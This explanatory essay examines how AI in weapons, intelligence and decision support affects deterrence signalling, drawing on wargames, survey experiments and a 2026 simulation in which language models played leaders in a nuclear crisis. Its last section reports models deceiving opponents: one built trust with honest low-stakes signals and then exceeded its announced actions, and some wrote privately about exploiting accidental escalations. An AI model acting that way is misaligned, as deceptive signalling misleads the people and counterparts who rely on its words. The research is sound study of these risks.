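# Can Adversaries Read Deterrence and Escalation Signals from AI-Driven Military Systems?

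## What a deterrent signal is, and what RAND's wargame found

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. States do this largely through signals, which are acts and statements that an opponent reads as evidence of a state's intentions or resolve, such as a head of government's warning or a naval exercise near disputed islands. The theory of how signals work dates mostly from the Cold War and assumes that people send and read them. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to operate weapons, sift intelligence about the other side and advise commanders, and analysts disagree about how well an adversary can read a signal when AI is involved. Nearly all the evidence comes from wargames, survey experiments and simulations rather than from real crises.

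### How a signal deters

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that a state threatening harm needs to know what its adversary treasures and fears. The adversary needs to know what will bring on the violence and what will prevent it. Convincing the adversary that it will not be attacked if it complies is called reassurance. Without reassurance, the adversary has little reason to comply, because it may be attacked anyway.

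The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the winter of 1982–83, splits the expected punishment into the cost an opponent thinks it would suffer and the probability it attaches to suffering it. Adding reassurance to his two terms gives a simple inequality. Let G be the opponent's expected gain from acting and C the cost of the punishment. Let p be the probability that punishment follows if the opponent acts, and q the probability that it comes even if the opponent holds back. Acting is then worth G − pC and holding back is worth −qC, so the opponent holds back when

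(p − q) × C > G.

A more credible threat raises p. If the same threat makes the opponent fear attack whatever it does, q rises too, and the sender may gain nothing.

Every term here is the opponent's own estimate, which the sender can easily get wrong. Jervis gives the example of Theodore Roosevelt, who warned during a civil conflict in Cuba that he would send in troops if anyone raided American property. Both Cuban factions understood the threat, but they thought an American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. Jervis argues that leaders often make such errors because they assume their own intentions are plain and rarely try to see their actions as the other side does. States try to reduce the risk of misreading through confidence-building measures, which are agreed or unilateral practices such as notifications and hotlines.

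An opponent may understand a threat and still not believe it. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill promised the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had first checked whether it was the right policy. Going to war over Poland, by contrast, was a policy, and governments can change their policies. To make such a threat believable, a state usually sends a costly signal, which is one that a bluffing state would find too expensive or too risky to send.

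Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state can make its signals credible. A state sinks costs when it spends money up front, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whether or not it later fights. It ties its hands when it makes a threat believable by making it harder for itself to back down later. In Fearon's model, backing down is hard because the domestic public punishes a leader who threatens and then retreats. Real military moves often do some of both, since mobilising an army is expensive and sending it home can embarrass the leader. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Fearon left open why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not hold in every real case.

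### Where AI enters

Some military software operates weapons. A ship's missile defences, for example, may pick out and fire at incoming missiles by themselves. The autonomy setting determines how far such a system may act without a person's approval. Autonomy is separate from crewing. An uncrewed system is an aircraft, vessel or vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a distant pilot or software steers it, while a crewed warship can carry defences that fire on their own.

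Other software interprets the opponent's signals, for instance by searching large volumes of intelligence for signs that an attack is coming. Software may also advise the decision-maker or make the decision itself. A decision-maker who relies on its advice may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Leaving the decision to software could also make a country's intentions harder to read. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* notes that in the Cuban missile crisis, how far the Soviet leaders were willing to go mattered more to Kennedy than the number of missiles on the island. If software had chosen the Soviet moves, it is not obvious whose willingness those moves would have revealed.

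Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that the features that make AI useful for threats can undermine reassurance. An autonomous response is more credible because it does not wait for a hesitant leader, provided the adversary knows about it. But if the state cannot readily take the decision back from the machine, or the adversary suspects that it cannot, the adversary may see no point in giving way. Similarly, a punishment that arrives too fast for the adversary to parry may also arrive too fast for anyone to call off. In the inequality, autonomy and speed each raise both p and q.

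Opacity can both weaken and support deterrence. Engineers often cannot reconstruct why a model produced a given output, and firms and armed forces also keep their systems secret. Lonergan sees this mainly as a handicap because it obscures capability and intent and makes a new weapon hard to demonstrate. But she also cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may be most useful for deception, which would preserve nuclear deterrence because a state that cannot confidently locate its enemy's forces will hesitate to try to destroy them. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, adds that an adversary may hold back because it cannot tell what an autonomous weapon will do. However, this uncertainty also makes reassurance difficult, because an adversary that complies still cannot tell what the weapon will do.

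Sacks also describes a case in which automation need not damage reassurance. A state blockades a stretch of sea with autonomous weapons that attack any foreign vessel coming within a set distance. Sacks considers this arrangement stable if the weapons behave predictably and the approaching side knows it, because both sides then know where the line is and what happens there. So the trouble seems to lie less in the absence of a human veto than in doubt about what will trigger the system. Sacks therefore favours testing such weapons where rivals can watch, though he acknowledges that armed forces want to keep their best systems secret. A state might also advertise a reliability that its weapons lack, but the bluff would work only until the other side began to doubt it.

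Lonergan offers these points as plausible propositions for others to test, not as experimental results. She also lists an opposing one, that deterrence should work better if AI gives states a more accurate picture of each other's capabilities and intentions.

### The game

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, had explored some of these questions five years earlier. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, is an exploratory study of conventional (non-nuclear) conflict. It draws on a wargame, an exercise in which people play the sides in an imagined conflict and must deal with the consequences of one another's moves. Wong described the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game takes place in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power, the United States, Japan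 and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if the sides make decisions at machine speed.

Junichi Fukuda described the game's moves in a December 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation. China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system. The attack did little harm because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. The United States and Japan then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, with their warships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China watched the exercises but took no action.

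China then attempted a limited blockade of Japan, with its AI directing a single destroyer to close one port. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in harbour. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank during these operations. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was intolerable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

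Those were the first deaths in the game. The designers had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, and until then the game had roughly followed that idea. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalled. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties despite the missile defences. The allies withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered striking China's carriers if play had continued.

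### What came from play and what came from the authors

RAND separates four insights from the game itself from a longer list of implications that its researchers drew.

Two of the insights concern crews. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, yet replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both can be true, because a force can lose some of its deterrent effect without anyone seeing the change as a withdrawal. The first insight fits the theory of costly signals. Sacks cites the brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961, an example of what the strategist Glenn Snyder called a plate-glass window. An attacker had to break it to get in, and breaking it would bring in the United States. Drones put no lives in an attacker's path. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* found in experiments that both sinking costs and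 tying hands could improve credibility when the costs were high, which gives some reason to doubt how much a cheap and replaceable machine can convey. The second insight is harder to explain from theory and needs evidence from more than one group of players.

The players also used autonomy settings to signal resolve. This is tying hands by technical means. In Fearon's version, a leader can still back down and face angry voters, whereas a ship on full autonomy may fire before anyone has decided anything. But an opponent cannot see a software setting from outside, and whoever switched it on can presumably switch it off. In Fukuda's account, China only observed the allies' exercise, and a blockade followed. The game is therefore good evidence that commanders might use this signal, but much weaker evidence that it works.

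RAND also concluded from the wargame that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts intensify a conflict though nobody intended them to. (Accidental escalation starts from something nobody meant to do at all.) CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists the extreme form, a "flash war", among the risks that other analysts have raised. Wong likewise said that the machines escalated in ways people neither expected nor could manage. In his retelling of the game, however, Fukuda blames the obscure logic of the machines' behaviour and the low psychological threshold for attacking something with nobody aboard. China may have thought that destroying empty ships and aircraft carried little risk, but the allies disagreed, and they chose to kill a crew. Speed does not clearly decide the outcome at any step in his account. Decision software chose the one-ship blockade,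 the move that most confused the Americans, and that choice had nothing to do with how quickly a weapon could fire.

The study's most quoted claim is that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The study draws this as an implication. Laird (2020), a co-author of the study, explains the reasoning at more length in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, which imagines an adversary that slows its operations to make room for diplomacy. A weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opening might treat the lull as a chance to press the attack. It might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how designers build the software, and they could presumably build it differently. Sacks nonetheless cites the RAND study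 to say that wargames have "demonstrated" this weakness in autonomous systems, which is more than RAND's own summary supports.

According to Fukuda, RAND also judged that escalation is less likely, and miscalculation less harmful, when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. Lost machines create less pressure to retaliate, and people can intervene. The riskier arrangement is the reverse, in which software decides and people are in the line of fire. In the game, the allies mostly resembled the safer arrangement and China the riskier one. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting for much of the game while China chose when to escalate. A government that expected the same result might conclude that it would lose by showing restraint.

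### How much one game can support

Wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables, as an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, notes, and they also put strong pressure on players to act that real leaders do not feel. That pressure makes a finding of escalation more likely. The machines in RAND's wargame were also imaginary, so their behaviour depended on people's assumptions about future software. Actual software may behave differently, which is one reason later researchers have run crisis simulations with language models.

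A wargame played once can show how its players reasoned. War on the Rocks says wargames are valuable for showing how and why people decide under stress, and Wong cites Schelling's remark that nobody, however clever, can list the things that have not occurred to them. A one-ship blockade of a single port is the sort of thing people might not think of in advance. RAND's game shows that informed people can find an AI-directed move unreadable and then blunder into a fight, but not how often they would.

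*Disrupting Deterrence* (Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, 2022), a later RAND study, reached a compatible view using a different method. It assessed eight emerging technologies using strategy documents, existing research, and Chinese and Russian views of deterrence. It concluded that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail, but that several interacting forms of automation carry very significant risks for the stability of deterrence. This conclusion is also expert judgement, and the study does not estimate how likely any particular outcome is.

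The 2020 game stayed below the nuclear level, so it provides no direct evidence about automated nuclear threats. It also does not test strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, or the second-strike forces that help to sustain it, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Its evidence about conventional war is limited too, because nobody played the same crisis with crews aboard the cargo ship and the aircraft that China destroyed. It is therefore unclear from the game whether the absence of crews made the conflict worse or delayed it. Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames on the loss of crewed and uncrewed aircraft help to fill this gap.

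## What adversaries infer when machines replace people or control the launch

### Losing a machine

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran the same crisis seven times and changed only whether the aircraft involved had a crew. He recruited 28 people with military experience and split them at random into teams of three to five. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. A fictional state, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a US ally with which Katunia has a territorial dispute. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a small intelligence plane, and that its four crew had died.

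All three teams that lost the crewed plane recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force nearby. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Lin-Greenberg calls this pattern remote-controlled restraint. Losing a drone gives planners less practical reason to destroy the rival's weapons and makes them less angry. The teams mostly discussed practical concerns, including how to deter the next attack without starting a war. Those that lost the crewed MC-12 talked about the crew and never mentioned the plane's price, though it costs about four times as much as a Predator, which could have skewed the comparison.

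Seven teams are too few for statistical analysis, and the two versions also differed in whether anyone died. Lin-Greenberg therefore gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey that varied whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, was captured or came home safely. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than an uncrewed one even when the pilot survived, so the deaths do not explain the whole difference. However, the players and respondents were military people, and elected leaders might give more weight to public opinion.

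An adversary that expects a mild response has less reason to hold its fire. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. Governments are also more willing to send drones. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), an account of a talk Lin-Greenberg gave that February, calls this the moral hazard effect and pairs it with the "escalation control" effect, in which retaliation is milder. Together, the two effects predict more confrontations but fewer that escalate. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) gives a recent European example. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without firing.

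In RAND's game, by contrast, the allies responded to the loss of uncrewed aircraft by sinking a crewed submarine. But they had already seen an uncrewed cargo ship sink, whereas Lin-Greenberg's teams faced a single shootdown. He expects restraint to weaken if attacks on drones continue and begin to hamper operations. An adversary could easily conclude from the first few shootdowns that attacking drones is safe, and then face retaliation when it shoots down more.

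The best-known real case is from June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. U.S. Central Command (2019) said the aircraft was in international airspace, which Iran denied. The drone cost about $130 million, but President Trump emphasized that "we didn't have a man or woman in the drone." The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says he ordered strikes on Iranian radar and missile batteries the next day, then called them off. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that he had come within ten minutes of launching them. Trump said the strikes might have killed 150 people, which was "not proportionate" to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

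The outcome fits remote-controlled restraint, but how Trump reached it fits less well, because he ordered the kind of strike that all four drone teams had avoided. Iran could have concluded that shooting down a drone was fairly safe, or that it had been lucky.

In Lin-Greenberg's games, a person on the ground flew the drone, so his results show the effects of removing people from danger but not of also letting software choose where the aircraft goes. If a remotely piloted aircraft crosses a border, the other side can at least assume that somebody steered it there, whereas an autonomous one may have crossed because of a fault or because its software calculated that the detour was useful. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* warns that unreliable systems may cross an adversary's threshold by accident, and that states have not settled where the thresholds for uncrewed systems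 lie. When China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, it called the device a hazard to navigation, while the United States claimed the legal immunity of a sovereign vessel.

### Whether a cheap force shows resolve

Restraint after losing a drone helps avoid war, but it may weaken deterrence. Even a bluffing state could risk a few drones, so sending them may reveal little about a state's resolve.

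Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that drones can make threats more believable in long wars. The target of a threat wants to know whether its opponent will keep fighting as well as whether it will start, and a state that loses no pilots can keep up a campaign for years. Zegart drew on surveys of 259 foreign officers studying at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford's summary of the research, her claim applies only to next-generation drones, essentially fighter jets without pilots, and to a state that has them threatening one that does not.

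Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, explain why those limits matter. A state is willing to fight when the value of the prize, multiplied by its chance of winning, exceeds its expected losses from the war. The greater those losses, the more it must sacrifice or risk to make its threat convincing. If the stronger side would lose very little in a war, its threat is already plausible, and a signal that requires little sacrifice is enough, such as massing autonomous weapons on a weak neighbour's border. Against an opponent that can devastate its cities, a state faces enormous losses however cheap its drones are, and massing them shows almost nothing about its willingness to bear those losses. They expect that between equals, risking soldiers' lives will become a stronger signal as machines make it less common. RAND's finding that crewed forces may deter better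 came from a game between major powers, where this argument would predict it.

Low-risk force may fail to reassure even weak opponents. In an article on armed drones in counterterrorism, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto argue that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes can badly hurt a group but make it harder to send clear threats or to assure the group of restraint. Zegart's argument explains why such a group would believe the threat, but not why it would believe that complying would spare it from punishment.

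### Handing the launch to a machine

Automating the launch decision could make a nuclear threat more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country with a second-strike force is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Strategists often compare this standoff to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. Putting missiles on high alert or giving junior officers permission to fire raises the risk of war, but somebody must still choose to launch. A computer has no fear of retaliation unless its programmers build in some equivalent. Automation could therefore commit a leader more firmly than a speech, although people would still have to build the system and switch it on, and might be able to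 override it.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a nuclear launch system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes as semi-autonomous. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

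Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. CSIS describes it as a fast, automated system for launching nuclear weapons and does not mention the officer. This matters for deterrence because an officer might refuse to launch. It is also unclear whether Russia still operates the system. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that some form of it may be active. They describe its purpose as defensive, to ensure retaliation if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership, which is an easier threat to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war.

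In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need a dead hand of its own. They wrote that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were shortening the time available to respond, so a first strike might cripple American command systems before anyone could order retaliation. They proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

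Few scholars would go that far. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study, quotes Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many uses for AI in nuclear deterrence but insist that accountable people must decide on any launch. Other critics point out that warning systems fail, as a Soviet one did in 1983, and that a machine would have almost no data on nuclear war to learn from. Hacking is another concern. In wargames run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, many players who found a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A dead hand might thus ensure retaliation after a strike that kills a country's leaders, but also give an enemy a new reason to attempt a first strike that relies on hacking the system.

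### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation would also help a state use nuclear threats to get away with an invasion. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

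The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to read one of the two versions. On average, those who read about the automated threat estimated a 12.3-percentage-point higher chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line. They were also less willing to cross it, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of the other group. The second study, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Readers again found the automated threat more credible. It also seemed to make them more willing to back down, but the difference was not statistically significant.

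A hypothetical example shows how a change of this size could matter. Suppose a target resists as long as p × L is less than V, where p is its estimate of the chance that crossing the line brings a nuclear strike, L is what it would lose in the strike, and V is what it gains by resisting rather than giving in. If V is 40 and L is 100, the target gives in once p exceeds 40%, so a rise from 35% to 47.3% would change its decision. The same 12.3-point rise from 10% would leave p below 40%, and the target would still resist. This may be one reason many respondents supported crossing the line in either version.

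The example leaves out reassurance. In the first study, automation also raised by more than 13 points people's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. This chance of punishment despite compliance is q in the earlier inequality. Since p and q rose by about the same amount, the average respondent had no more reason to comply than before, yet respondents were somewhat more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself encourage a target to give in. This makes sense if the target expects Russia to switch the system off afterwards, but Putin's threat in the scenario doesn't promise that.

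The third study showed both versions, in random order, to 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024. Their answers do not fit the simple model, even leaving accidents aside. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated. In the example, p × L would be about 39 in both cases, just below 40, and the target would resist in both. But support among the MPs for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, though the shift on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18 of a point. The MPs also did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely.

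Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Uncertainty alone makes no difference in the example, since an MP who thinks the chance could equally be 19% or 59% has the same average estimate as one who is certain it is 39%. This explanation works only if MPs dislike the uncertainty itself or give extra weight to the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. That would lower V, and if V fell from 40 to 38, an estimate of 39% would be enough to make the target yield. Automation would then have given MPs an excuse to back down but no new information about Russia's resolve.

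The study did not test either explanation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest and note that many people did not change their views.

### Seeing the setting

The scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the launch system was on. A real government would probably lack that confirmation. Including it was a reasonable way to compare two strong threats, but it removed the hardest part of reading the signal. An opponent can hear a leader's public threat but cannot see whether a launch system is on, just as opponents in RAND's wargame could not see the ships' autonomy settings.

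Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that it is difficult to convince an adversary that a launch is automated. A state is very unlikely to show its launch software to an enemy that might find a flaw in it. Leaders also dislike giving up control, so an opponent has good reason to doubt that they have. And if automation makes threats more effective, a state can try to get the same benefit by falsely claiming to have automated. Still, a public announcement would put the leader's reputation at stake, a test might show that the system exists, and spies or intercepted messages might confirm that it is on. The claim would also be easier to believe from a leader who was losing a war or did not trust his own officers.

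They add that a target does not need to be certain, and that a "reasonable non-zero probability" might be enough to make it consider backing down. This may be true, but the experiments did not vary how sure respondents were. In the invented example, suppose the target puts the chance of a strike at 35% if the system is off and 47.3% if it is on. It will give in only if it thinks the chance that the system is on exceeds about 41%, so a vague suspicion would not be enough. Even a confirmed sighting would not show whether Putin had really given up control, because he might still be able to switch the system off.

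In games it ran in early 2023, CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear-armed state defending an ally against Purple, a nuclear-armed rival whose moves the designers had scripted to escalate over three rounds. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how much Purple relied on it.

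CSIS found no observable effect on strategy. Both groups combined diplomacy with economic and military pressure, and they did not differ significantly in how forceful their opening moves were, which parts of Purple's forces they chose to attack or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the third round, however, after Purple had launched widespread conventional strikes, the group that did not understand Purple's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks. Its members argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". The better-informed group launched more limited strikes and talked about leaving a way out that both Purple's leaders and their algorithms could recognise.

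With 29 players, the games could easily have missed a real effect. There were also several comparisons, so one significant result might be due to chance. That result is still plausible, since ignorance about a rival's software may matter little during diplomacy and more once missiles have been launched. The games did not test whether AI itself causes escalation, because Purple followed the same script for both groups.

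CSIS's second main finding was that states will choose different targets as they learn to attack each other's battle networks, the linked sensors, communications and computers that guide their forces. Some players wanted to disrupt the software advising Purple's leaders, hoping to slow the crisis and give people time to think. Others feared that cutting communications would leave Purple's algorithms working from outdated information and giving worse advice. CSIS warns that blinding a nuclear-armed rival could set off a dead hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter, a broken link would not trigger it unless its sensors also detected a nuclear explosion. A newer system might have different conditions, and an attacker might not know them.

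## How well warning software and language models interpret signals

Governments often learn of an opponent's moves through sensors and software, which filter the evidence before leaders see it. This filtering produced errors well before armed forces began using machine learning, in which software derives rules from examples rather than following rules written by programmers.

### Two failures

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Tensions were high after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, but Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had picked up nothing.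 He later said he had never been certain. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov based his doubts on a view of an attacker's goals, which the software lacked. He could have been wrong, because a small strike aimed at Soviet commanders was possible. One person with strategic knowledge and a second source of evidence caught one error, which is little evidence of how often machine learning would fail. A detector trained on examples of that kind of reflection might not have raised the alarm, but it could still have failed on something missing from its training data.

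In the Iraq war of 2003, people did not catch the error. On 23 March a Patriot, an American air-defence system, classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. These systems also followed programmed rules, so the deaths don't show how often machine learning makes errors. But they suggest that human supervision adds little when the supervisor has almost no time and nothing to check the software against.

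People can also reject a system's correct reading. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

### What an alarm means

How seriously to take an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Consider an invented detector that catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no attack. Let p be the probability of an attack before the alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

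P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99p / [0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)].

In quiet times p, the probability of attack before the alarm, might be 1 in 100,000, and an alarm would then mean only about a 1% chance of attack. In a crisis p might be 1 in 100, and the same alarm would mean about a 91% chance. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but p comes from a political judgment about the opponent, not from the sensor.

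The formula can also account for Petrov's point about the five missiles. Suppose that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms typically show just a few. The 0.99 then falls to about 0.01, and the crisis figure drops from 91% to about 9%. If a second detector is equally good and its errors are independent of the first one's, a second alarm in quiet times raises the probability of a real attack from 1% to about 91%. But two programs trained on the same data may well make the same mistake, and the second alarm would then raise the probability much less.

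A convincing deterrent threat may raise the opponent's estimate of p and so make the opponent more likely to believe the next false alarm.

### Whether people accept the machine's reading

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young members of the public from nine countries for automation bias. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

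In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18% and 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and accuracy in practice rounds. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public.

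Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make undue distrust much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, and a cadet who kept such an answer was not rejecting the advice.

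The results are mildly reassuring about trained officers. However, the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI by 2025 might explain some of the gap between them. The task was also easier to check than most intelligence, because participants could look at a wing again. An official whose software reports that a rival is preparing to attack cannot confirm it that way.

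### A nuclear crisis played by language models

Identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging what a rival intends. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, argued in 2021 that AI lacks the bodily and emotional basis of human strategic judgment, for better and for worse. He thinks intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis, for example. RAND similarly predicted that machines would misread de-escalation. But Payne's later simulation study, *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), complicates his argument because its language models often predicted their opponents' moves fairly well.

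Three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and, separately, a private action from a ladder of 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two sides moved simultaneously. According to Payne's fullest description of the procedure, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, alongside the action. If so, a signal could help build a reputation but could not warn the opponent about the move it accompanied.

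The models' signals matched their actions about 70% of the time on average, with GPT-5.2 at 75%, Claude at 72% and Gemini at 50%. Claude's signals matched 84% of its low-level actions. However, it went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it when they rose.

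The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and counted an action as a match if it fell within 50 points of the signal. All the conventional options lie between 3 and 100, so a model that announced limited air strikes and then launched an all-out conventional war would count as a match. The nuclear options are mostly 75 to 150 points apart, so a single step up usually counts as a mismatch. Over all its turns, Claude went well beyond its signal 18% of the time and fell well short 11%.

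The worst misreadings came in games with deadlines. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and acted on it. Its opponents read this correctly and took advantage, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Its earlier restraint had been poor evidence of what it would do when it was about to lose. However, time pressure may not explain the whole change, because the deadline games also used different scenarios, including one in which players were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

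No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but their mildest action was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did in 6.9% of moves. The games therefore cannot show whether a model would recognise a concession. The rules also discouraged concessions, because the side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

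### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even a verbal warning, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with an option up to three steps higher. Only the model whose choice was replaced learned that the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the opponent, but none explicitly did, and some wrote privately about exploiting the confusion. Their opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate.

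Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. Bayes' rule suggests that it was not always an error. Claude often went beyond its nuclear signals on purpose, so an opponent that saw it do so again had good reason to assume intent. An accident was a more plausible explanation when GPT-5.2 exceeded its signals, because it rarely did so. Admitting an accident might not have helped much, because a state that had escalated deliberately could make the same claim just as easily.

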